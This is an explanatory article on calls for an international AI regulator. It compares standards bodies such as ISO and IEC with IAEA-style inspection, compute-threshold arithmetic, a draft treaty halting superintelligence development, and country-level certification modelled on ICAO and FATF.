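# Calls for an international AI regulator and the role of ISO and IEC standards

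## What a regulator does and what a standards body does

Artificial intelligence has no international regulator, meaning a public body with the legal power to set rules for AI developers across borders, check whether they comply and impose consequences when they do not. Heads of government, United Nations officials, researchers and the chiefs of AI companies have called for one, though some of the bodies proposed under that name would do much less. Two organisations in Geneva, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), already publish international standards for AI. A standard is a document of agreed requirements or guidance. Companies follow it by choice, unless a law or a contract obliges them to, and can pay an auditor to confirm that they do. Regulators and standards bodies are easily confused because both write requirements,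 but their powers differ greatly.

### Frontier models and the limits of national rules

Most of the calls concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term has no settled meaning, and *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit count a model as frontier if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models in capability. Other writers count a model only if it could also endanger public safety, and some dismiss the idea as hype. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines frontier AI as the most capable subset of general-purpose AI.

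A regulator has to specify which models a rule covers. Some governments use a numerical threshold of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. But developers can now make a model more capable after training by using more compute when it answers a question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, warns that this may weaken such thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds and defines the frontier by capability alone, but capability is harder to measure than compute.

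A government acting alone has limited control over these models because they cross borders. People in Nairobi can be using a model from Silicon Valley within seconds, as Jianyun Huang, a researcher in international law at Sun Yat-sen University, notes in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026). Of the notable models of 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most governments can therefore regulate how people use frontier models but have little control over how companies build them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) concluded that because a model misused in one country can do damage in another, national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the state that adopts it.

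Developers can also move to avoid regulation, or threaten to. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will push AI development towards places with minimal oversight. The paper treats this warning as part of a mistaken argument for giving up safety rules to gain speed. Such warnings call for some caution, since much of the testimony about firms and founders leaving comes from an industry that benefits from light rules. A company that moves its laboratory escapes rules on how it trains a model, but a country can still set conditions for selling the model to its citizens.

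The fear of falling behind rivals is probably the harder obstacle. A government may be willing to slow its own developers for safety only if its rivals do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off and notes that it becomes harder when a country believes that others have no comparable measures. A shared rule would help only if each government could see that the others were keeping it. The same report notes that coordination also requires states to give up some sovereignty and leaves them less room to experiment with different rules, and that negotiations among countries with different values can drag on.

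### Four jobs under one name

"Global AI governance" can mean setting rules, checking compliance, enforcing the rules, or building a shared scientific understanding of the risks. In other fields, separate bodies often do these jobs. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards for civil aviation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are keeping their commitments, and reports violations to the UN Security Council. The Security Council can then enforce those commitments by ordering sanctions that every UN member must apply. The usual model for building shared scientific understanding is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published climate research for governments but does not set emissions limits.

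Enforcement is the scarcest of these. The United States and China can each veto any sanctions resolution in the Security Council, and developers based in the two countries made nearly nine in ten of the notable models just mentioned. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that critics of an "IAEA for AI" often point to the agency's own difficulties with enforcement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists weak compliance and the mild consequences of violations among the problems. It proposes continuously assessing each country's record and counting violations against its international reputation, which may influence some governments but imposes no penalty.

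Ho and colleagues divide the work more finely, into eight functions, and group four of them under international rulemaking and enforcement: setting safety norms and standards, helping others to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Even that list does not include a power to punish. When they looked for existing international efforts in 2023, they listed ISO and IEC for setting standards and semiconductor export controls for controlling inputs, but nobody for monitoring compliance.

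Scholars disagree about whether one organisation should do several of these jobs. Huang wants a treaty body to write safety standards, monitor compliance and coordinate enforcement. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites others who expect a looser "regime complex" of overlapping institutions.

### From declaration to treaty

Nearly the same sentence about testing a model before release can appear in a summit declaration, a technical standard and a treaty, but have quite different legal effects in each.

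| Document | Does a legal duty arise? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration or voluntary commitment | No | Nobody |
| Technical standard on its own | No | Nobody |
| Standard named in a contract | Yes, under the contract | The party that promised to follow it |
| Standard that a national law requires | Yes, under that law | Everyone the law covers, companies included |
| Treaty that a state has signed but not ratified | Only a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose | The state that signed |
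| Ratified treaty in force | Yes, under international law | The states that ratified it |

A technical standard goes further than a declaration because it is precise enough for an auditor to check compliance against and for a legislator to borrow, but by itself it binds no one. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, calls its standards Recommendations and says they have "non-mandatory status until they are adopted in national laws". Even a reference in a treaty may not make a standard binding. ITU's International Telecommunication Regulations, which are a treaty, include a clause clarifying that a reference to a Recommendation does not give it the treaty's legal status.

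Governments can still give standards legal effect. A law can require compliance with a standard, or accept it as enough to meet a broader requirement, as the European Union does with its harmonised standards. A standard cannot extend the law. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that wants governments to rely more on standards, concedes in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards are no substitute for the role of governments.

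A treaty on frontier models would be the most binding option, but its duties would fall on states. It would normally reach a company only after the company's government had ratified it and passed a law to carry it out. Treaty duties can also be light. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, which created ICAO, a state that departs from an aviation standard must notify ICAO of the difference. Huang credits this rule with near-universal adoption of the standards, because each state's departures are visible to its peers. It is much less certain that visibility would work as well between governments that regard AI as a contest.

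### Who belongs to ISO, IEC and ITU

ISO's members are national standards bodies from 173 countries, with one body representing each country. Companies and individuals cannot join. Full members vote, correspondent members observe meetings, and subscriber members, typically from smaller economies, follow the work without taking part. Members pay subscriptions in proportion to their country's national income and trade, and ISO also earns money by selling its standards. National bodies and individual experts often pay for their own participation, so much of the cost of writing standards falls outside ISO's central budget.

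The IEC has done similar work for electrical and electronic technology since 1906. IEC (2026) reported that in 2025 it had 89 member countries, with one vote each, and 78 affiliate countries, which pay no membership dues and can use many of the standards for free. The American member is a committee within the American National Standards Institute, a private non-profit organisation that handles the annual dues. The IEC's income in 2025 was CHF 36.1 million, including CHF 17.2 million from sales of standards and royalties on them, CHF 13.2 million from membership dues and CHF 5.2 million from its testing and certification systems. The IEC lists standards becoming free of charge among the risks to its business. Because standards supply nearly half its income, it has a reason to resist that change, even where a law relies on them. ISO and IEC write their AI standards together through SC 42, a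 subcommittee of ISO/IEC JTC 1 that first met in April 2018 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024).

ITU is an intergovernmental organisation with 194 member states. Companies and universities can join and work on its standards, but governments control it. Each state chooses how much to contribute, from a sixteenth of a unit to 40 units. ITU's *How we are funded* puts a unit at CHF 318,000 a year, so a state pays between about CHF 20,000 and CHF 12.7 million a year. Members, including companies and universities, provide around 75% of the funding. The rest comes mainly from charges, such as fees for registering satellite networks. ITU's budget for 2026 and 2027 is CHF 327 million.

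*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the 179 states at ITU's governing conference in Doha in November 2026 agreed on priorities for its work, including support for international AI standards. Doing more standards work does not give an organization authority over developers. ISO and IEC are non-governmental associations that can publish, revise or withdraw a document, but they have no legal power over a firm that ignores it. ITU has treaties that bind its member states, but if a telephone operator breaks the rules, the government of the country where it operates has to deal with it.

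### How a refrigerator gets its certificate

Standards bodies also do not check compliance themselves; other organizations do. For example, the IEC publishes a safety standard for refrigerators, with requirements for the appliance and methods for testing it. A manufacturer that wants to prove that its refrigerator meets the standard needs a conformity assessment, the general name for testing, inspection, audit and certification. A laboratory tests a sample for such things as electrical leakage and writes a report. An independent certification body then reviews the evidence and issues a certificate that the refrigerator meets the standard.

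The buyer now has to trust the certifier, which may get its income from manufacturers' fees. Accreditation is meant to deal with this problem. An accreditation body, usually one for each country, examines certifiers and laboratories, rather than the refrigerator itself, and formally recognises the competent ones.

By the IEC's count, its certification scheme for electrical equipment had 95 national certification bodies and 605 testing laboratories in 2025, and they issued 134,387 test certificates that year. Participants accept one another's results, so a manufacturer can test a product once and sell it in many countries. The IEC does not certify products itself. If a certified refrigerator turns out to be dangerous, the certifier can withdraw the certificate and shops can stop selling the refrigerator, but only a public authority acting under a product safety law can order it off the market.

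The chain depends on tests that measure what matters. Such tests exist for refrigerators, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, and that good results in tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use. An accredited auditor can confirm that a company followed a procedure, but accreditation does not give the auditor a way to confirm that the company's model is safe, because nobody has invented a test for that.

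The same questions therefore apply to a treaty, an inspection agency or a standard for frontier models as to the arrangements for refrigerators: who sets the rule, who checks that developers keep it, what follows a breach, and who takes part. Participation can matter more than the rest, since an agency with strict rules and good inspectors would still miss most frontier models if the United States and China did not join.

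## An inspection agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency

The best-known design for an international AI regulator came from OpenAI. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They proposed that any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute should answer to an international authority. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Smaller projects would need no licence or audit, and each country would still decide matters such as what an AI may say. The founders suggested that companies adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily and that individual countries then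 put it into practice. They did not say which countries would belong to the agency. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

OpenAI has repeated the comparison with the IAEA several times since, but its later proposals involve much less inspection. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman again asked for a body like the IAEA. *Sam Altman called for the creation of an “IAEA for artificial intelligence”* (Kalak, 2026) reported that it would coordinate risk assessment and transparency. In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a body led by the United States with China as a member. Lehane thought that governments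 could build it by linking the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the AI safety institutes of other countries, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). This would let the institutes compare results, but would not give any of them the right to enter a foreign data centre. White House officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

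The proposals of the following months were more ambitious about slowing AI down but vaguer about inspection. In June 2026 OpenAI wrote that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development when needed. Semafor noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both said that year that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down alone. In July Altman proposed a "US-led international forum" in the *Financial Times*. According to the passage Lehane quotes in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), it would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. The threat of losing access might sway a country that depends on American models, but it would have little effect on China, which builds its own. Brookings'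 *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept a similar offer from the companies only if the results were enforceable. By September, Lehane was calling for "compatible" international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), which did not mention an agency.

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the computer scientist Wendy Hall want an agency that belongs to neither the companies nor the leading powers. Both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, and they criticised Altman's forum for leaving the UN out. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), they propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting,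 help governments build up their own regulators, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. It would not license every model. A coalition of willing states could start it without a universal treaty. Chesterman and Hall name the United Kingdom, France, India, Japan and the Gulf states among the candidates, and argue that the United States and China, though indispensable in the long run, should not be able to delay its launch.

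Most of the work of Chesterman and Hall's agency would need no right of entry, so starting without those two countries would weaken it less than it would the 2023 version. For the same reason, their agency would have little in common with the IAEA beyond a similar name.

### From a declaration to the Security Council

SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) summarises the appeal of the nuclear precedent: the IAEA began in 1957, while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, so rivals can evidently govern a dangerous technology together. This takes several steps, each dependent on the one before.

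The agency's founding treaty, called its statute, gives it the tasks of promoting the peaceful use of nuclear energy and ensuring, as far as possible, that this use does not serve military purposes. A country's duty to admit inspectors comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, and not from IAEA membership alone. Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree to accept safeguards, the agency's word for the checks that keep nuclear material in civilian use. Each of these states then concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which sets out what the state must report and what inspectors may see.

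The state next declares its nuclear material by sending the IAEA a physical inventory listing for each facility, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of every item there. Inspectors visit and take their own measurements, and analysts compare these with the listing in a material balance evaluation. A plant should still hold the uranium it had at the start of the year, plus what it received and minus what it shipped. A shortfall may mean that somebody has diverted material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which draws on these practices for a draft AI treaty, counts over 700 declared nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring. Between visits the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

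Analysts also use news reports, satellite images, trade data and tips from other governments. Krawec, in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026), attributes much of the system's reliability to this overlap, because a state that falsifies its declaration must also avoid detection by the instruments and by everyone else who is watching. The agency reaches a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

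If the evidence points to a violation, the matter goes to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can call on the state to remedy the violation and can report it to the Security Council. The IAEA's own powers end there, as Wasil stresses in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024).

This system is an awkward model for AI because its full checks apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An exact copy for AI would inspect nearly everyone except the United States and China, where most frontier models come from. The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent, because in those the strongest powers inspected each other. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of former missile plants for thirteen years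 and weigh or sometimes x-ray vehicles that came out. Under START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, the two sides carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years.

### From uranium lists to hardware lists

Most of the debate about an "IAEA for AI" concerns the institution as a whole. Krawec examines 24 tools that IAEA analysts use and looks for a counterpart to each in model development and compute use, without taking a side in the debate. Krawec rates each tool on its technical difficulty, whether one country or organisation could introduce it alone, who would want to, and how soon it could work.

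The agency's database of public information is the easiest part to copy. Software collects news, company announcements, scientific papers, images and social media posts twice a day, labels them by country and facility, and ranks them by relevance. Analysts then confirm or discard each item. An AI version could gather model releases, patents, corporate disclosures and shipping records for computer hardware, but it would include a secret project only if information about it leaked. Independent researchers could build the database without permission from any government or company. Krawec rates its feasibility as high but concedes that its coverage would be incomplete.

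The IAEA also has a voluntary reporting scheme, under which states can report extra information, such as their trade in uranium ore concentrate, or report monthly instead of yearly. AI companies already do something similar when they publish system cards, which describe a new model's capabilities, risks and test results. Krawec would like them to add known cases of misuse, the results of testers' attempts to make a model misbehave, and news of outside audits. This rates as moderately feasible because it depends on the companies' goodwill, though the prospect of stricter laws might encourage them.

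The physical inventory listing would become a hardware inventory report. A developer or data centre operator would list its chips, servers, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems, and send the list confidentially to a central authority. The idea is sound, but its feasibility is low because nobody has the power to demand the list. The other steps have the same problem, since AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's statute, safeguards agreements or Board of Governors.

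Inspectors would learn less from a perfect inventory of chips than from one of uranium. Diverting nuclear material to a bomb leaves a shortfall in the inventory, whereas chips used to train a forbidden model would still be there to count. AI inspectors would therefore need to know how much computing the chips had done and for what purpose, as well as how many there were.

### Counting chip-days

The natural unit for such an inspector is the chip-day, one chip running for one day. Nvidia's H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data and for other chips. At 40% use, it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP at that rate takes 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is about 2.9 million chip-days.

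| Training compute | Chip-days | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 29,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29,000 | 290 |
| 10²² FLOP | 290 | 3 |

A data centre with 29,000 H100-equivalent chips is hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as about 10,000, partly from their size and electricity use. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A developer could use fewer than 10,000 chips for longer, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then take more than 290 days, giving inspectors more time to hear about it. The 290 chips for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would fit into an ordinary building, and finding them would depend more on sales records and informants than on satellites.

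A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective each year because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take 10²⁴ FLOP a little over four years later, and 290 chips could do in 100 days what had needed 29,000. In just under seven years, 16 chips would be enough. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years of average progress, and another such advance might come with little warning.

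Faster chips cause a different problem, because they let someone break a legal FLOP limit in a smaller building. The limit still means the same thing, since faster chips do not change the number of operations in a training run. With chips ten times as fast, the 10²⁶ FLOP run would need 2,900 of them for 100 days. An agency could respond by lowering its thresholds, but each reduction would give it many more sites to watch and burden more legitimate users.

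### A treaty that bans the research too

Scher and colleagues concluded from this arithmetic that a limit on compute can last only if the research that undermines it also stops. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. It is much stricter than other proposals for slowing down. For example, a report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) recommends a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, with development continuing over about a decade instead of a single year.

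The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Because companies could get around this by improving existing models, it also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train a finished model further. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval. The developer would hand over its training code, provide supervised access to its data and estimate the compute in advance. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China would check that the code used only approved techniques, and would have to agree in writing before training began. Anyone could train freely below 10²² FLOP. Frontier models already exceeded the upper limit when Scher and colleagues wrote. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above that limit. The agreement could not recall those models, many of which anyone can download,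 but it would prevent large modifications to them.

To enforce these limits, the agreement would require any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. By the same deadline, each state would submit a register of the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of its chips, which it would then update at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval from the coalition's technical body. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. The threshold of 16 comes from the training limits. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions (chips running at lower numerical precision and 50% use), 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

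Monitoring would begin in the chip factories, so that every new chip was registered before it reached a customer. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In the declared data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of the declared work to check the operator's account. If they could not establish what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but is not a party to the NPT, so the draft recommends copying the agreement with the United States and the IAEA under which Taiwan already accepts the agency's inspections.

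The restrictions on research are the most controversial part. They cover more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, and better AI chips, but not applications such as drug discovery. Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked, place auditors in some organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, which they consider few enough to monitor. They acknowledge that a small group with an unconventional idea and ordinary hardware could escape notice. They also accept that governments might abuse these powers, but argue that the current race could concentrate power even more.

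An Executive Council would govern the coalition, at first with only two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. This arrangement makes sense diplomatically, but it weakens one of the draft's main checks, the challenge inspection. A state that suspects cheating can request one, and the suspected country must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's call. Because the Council decides by consensus, however, China could block an inspection in China and the United States could block one in Texas. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by requiring the technical body to share everything it learns with them. It is hard to know whether either government would trust an agreement that let it monitor the other but not always inspect its sites.

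The draft goes much further than the nuclear system in responding to violations. The Council can call for sanctions or require a state to give up hardware. If there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the coalition, is trying to build superintelligence, any member may take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. These are meant as a last resort. The member must explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat ends, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate.

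The draft says that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and it proposes reaching one in stages, starting with transparency measures. It also assumed that controlling training would suffice, because in August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to do much towards building superintelligence. If models could substantially automate AI research, it says, governments would also have to control how people use them, which is far more intrusive. By September 2026 Lehane was reporting that OpenAI's agents could perform some tasks that take skilled researchers several days, and that AI was already accelerating parts of the company's research. That is not yet full automation, but it makes controlling training alone less likely to remain sufficient.

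### No fissile material, and perfect copies

Afina and Lewis argued in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), published by the London think tank Chatham House, that the comparison is mistaken. Nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, that are hard to obtain and that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI is essentially software with uses throughout society, and it requires no comparable material.

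The best reply is that the most capable models do need a physical ingredient, which is chips. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, considers their supply easier to monitor than nuclear materials, because the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only manufacturer of the lithography machines needed to make them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory that AI chips use. This advantage may not last, because China is developing its own supply chain, but for now Afina and Lewis seem to be wrong about containment for runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Their objection becomes stronger as the required compute falls, and it would be close to decisive at 16 chips. Inspectors can also swab a room for signs that it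 once held enriched uranium, but they have no comparable test for what a chip computed last month.

The problem of copying is harder to answer. A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who obtains the file can run the model without repeating the training. Unlike stolen plutonium, a stolen model is still in the place it was taken from. Brundage would have inspectors check that nobody carries weights out on a thumb drive, which might deter theft but would not stop developers from deliberately publishing their weights. Lehane expects models from around the world, including open ones, to keep getting closer to the September 2026 frontier. An inspectorate would have to act before or during training because it could not gather up the copies afterwards. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement around this limit, which is also why they are unwilling to wait.

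Afina and Lewis also objected in 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what nuclear weapons could do before governments founded the IAEA. They preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, along with product approval like that of the US Food and Drug Administration. Their point about evidence has held up less well. Three years later, Chesterman and Hall wrote that the risks were "no longer speculative" and pointed to AI's growing cyber capabilities and to newly revealed security weaknesses in systems worldwide. Still, nothing has yet frightened governments as the atomic bomb did, and Wasil is probably right that an agency with real powers would need a broader consensus about the danger.

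### Which checks would work today

Finding the largest data centres is the most mature part of verification. Companies announce many of them, and the buildings and their power supply are visible from outside. Scher and colleagues believe that states could locate the big sites within days or weeks, but that moving smaller groups of chips into declared facilities would take longer. Human inspectors are also available now. The United States stations two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant, so there is precedent for permanent government staff in a private facility.

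Seeing what the chips are doing is harder. One fairly simple method is for inspectors to allow only slow cable connections between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a finished model), so the operator could still serve customers but could not easily train anything large. The method would fail if somebody found a good way to train over slow connections, so the draft agreement restricts research on the subject. Telling harmless inference from dangerous inference is harder still, and Scher and colleagues do not claim to know how difficult it would be. Companies screen their users' requests for signs of weapons work, but it is unclear how much they miss.

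Scher and colleagues see no substitute for on-site inspectors until chips that report on themselves have been developed and installed. Such chips would be the most convenient solution because inspectors would not have to travel. The paper relies on a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms able to withstand a competent state that would try to cheat but feared exposure, although weaker versions might take only months. Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress in the year after that estimate and thought that the full two to five years still lay ahead. Manufacturers would then have to build the new chips or technicians would have to refit the old ones, which might take another one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were.

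In July 2026 researchers at AI laboratories also called for government support for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately, Fortune (2026) reported. Krawec adds that no formal standards exist for verifying how companies develop AI, so two inspectors could examine the same data centre and disagree about what counts as compliance. Krawec proposes starting with an international research initiative on verification, perhaps within the Global Partnership on AI, a programme of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The initiative would not require a treaty and could run while governments debate the remaining issues.

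### After the inspectors report

Better tools would not settle what happens after inspectors find a violation, and Iran is the obvious test case. After whistleblowers exposed its secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s, the IAEA inspected, found violations and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. Under a negotiated agreement that took effect in 2016, Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The system had worked much as its designers intended until the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. The first Trump administration argued that the deal gave away too much and did not provide for adequate inspection, which the deal's supporters disputed. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and the United States joined in nine days later. Afina and Lewis had still counted Iran among the agency's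 successes two years before the bombing.

Brundage points out that Iran was bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about it. The United States and Israel disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and inspectors find a decision much harder to verify than the presence of centrifuges. Inspectors of AI would face a similar problem. They may be able to confirm that a data centre is running an approved model but miss that the company has turned off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

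Wasil finds the same weakness in the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does for chemical weapons roughly what the IAEA does for nuclear material. In 2021 the organisation suspended some of Syria's privileges for violating the ban on these weapons, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Syria's ally Russia has a veto. When the United States concluded in 2024 that Russia itself had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, the organisation did not open an official investigation. Consequences depended on agreement among the great powers, so detecting a violation achieved very little when the violator was one of them or an ally.

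Inspection can still be useful. Wasil argues that even if compliance rises and falls, agreements can give safety research the time it needs. Brundage thinks it plausible that the crisis of 2025 would not have happened if the nuclear deal with Iran had survived. The deal kept Iran about a year away from a bomb (its "breakout time"), which is long enough for diplomats to attempt a response. For AI, the interval might be months if the dangerous step is a large training run, or hours if it is a software change on machines that are already running. Brundage does not claim to know which, but suggests that AI auditors might one day be fast enough to help.

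The Protective Actions in the draft agreement are an attempt to do without the Security Council, and they might be credible against a small state. They are much less credible between the United States and China, because a strike by either on the other's data centres could start a war between nuclear powers. The more likely penalty for cheating is that the other side resumes its own training. That deters cheating only if inspectors discover it while the other side can still catch up, so the detection method and the breakout time probably matter more than any list of sanctions in the treaty.

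## Certifying countries instead of companies

An international inspection agency would have to send foreign inspectors into American and Chinese data centres, then depend on the Security Council to punish violations. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way around both problems, called jurisdictional certification. Each country's own regulator would license and inspect its developers, while a new International AI Organization (IAIO) would set minimum standards and audit the regulators. Countries that passed would be certified, and would restrict trade with those that did not. This resembles accreditation, in which a body assesses the certifiers rather than the products they certify.

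The proposal deliberately keeps foreign inspectors out of AI companies. An inspector who examines a frontier developer closely may learn its algorithms and training techniques, and some governments would probably try to use an international agency to obtain a rival's secrets. With national regulators as a "firewall", less of this information would leave the country. However, other countries would have to trust the American regulator's judgment of American companies. The IAIO would check that a country had adopted the standards and could enforce them, but a regulator that wanted to protect a national champion could still show auditors records that made its enforcement look adequate.

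### Aircraft, ships and money

The design borrows from three existing organisations. In aviation, ICAO audits states' ability to supervise safety. *Safety Oversight*, an aviation reference page, lists eight elements that the auditors look for, including aviation law, qualified staff, licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety concerns. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 states, or 97% of its members (ICAO, 2025). Even powerful regulators are audited, and The Air Current reported that an audit of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found no significant safety concern. However, states can delay the process, and ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* records ten activities postponed at their request.

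ICAO cannot ground an aircraft, but individual countries can enforce its standards. The FAA assesses whether foreign regulators meet them, and can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if its regulator does not. China accepts foreign crew licences only if they meet ICAO's minimum standards. Countries that fail can also get help. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train staff, and the country resolved a significant safety concern. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, but better aircraft must explain part of that improvement.

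The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, works in much the same way. It audits states and has no enforcement powers, but other countries can detain a non-compliant state's ships or refuse them entry to port.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) offers the best evidence on whether such pressure works, because economists can measure money leaving a country. Its members, fewer than 40 countries, write recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, and most other countries have committed to following them. An evaluation starts with the country's laws. Experts then visit and use 11 "immediate outcomes" to judge whether the authorities apply those laws. The country can dispute the draft report before the members discuss and publish it.

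If the deficiencies are serious enough, the members may put the country on the "grey list". FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) explains that a listed country has committed to fixing its deficiencies within agreed timeframes, under closer monitoring. Algeria and Namibia came off the list in June 2026 after completing their action plans and passing on-site visits, according to FATF (2026). FATF added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina at the same meeting, U.S. Treasury (2026) reported. Iran stayed on the separate black list, and FATF called for countermeasures against it.

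### What a grey-listing costs

Verastegui Lira (2026) notes in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* that grey-listing doesn't formally restrict transactions, but banks may avoid a listed country because dealing with it is riskier for them. Verastegui Lira estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million a quarter for a country that produces $100 billion a year. Leaving the list restores only 40% to 70% of the loss. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in the International Monetary Fund working paper *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, also found a large and statistically significant fall in inflows.

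Other researchers, using a more complete record of listings, found no significant correlation between listing and bank liabilities, portfolio investment, direct investment or World Bank aid. They suspect that banks rely less on the lists than on detailed profiles of individual clients bought from specialist firms. But they think governments expect listing to cause damage and change their laws to avoid it, so the threat may work even if listing does little harm.

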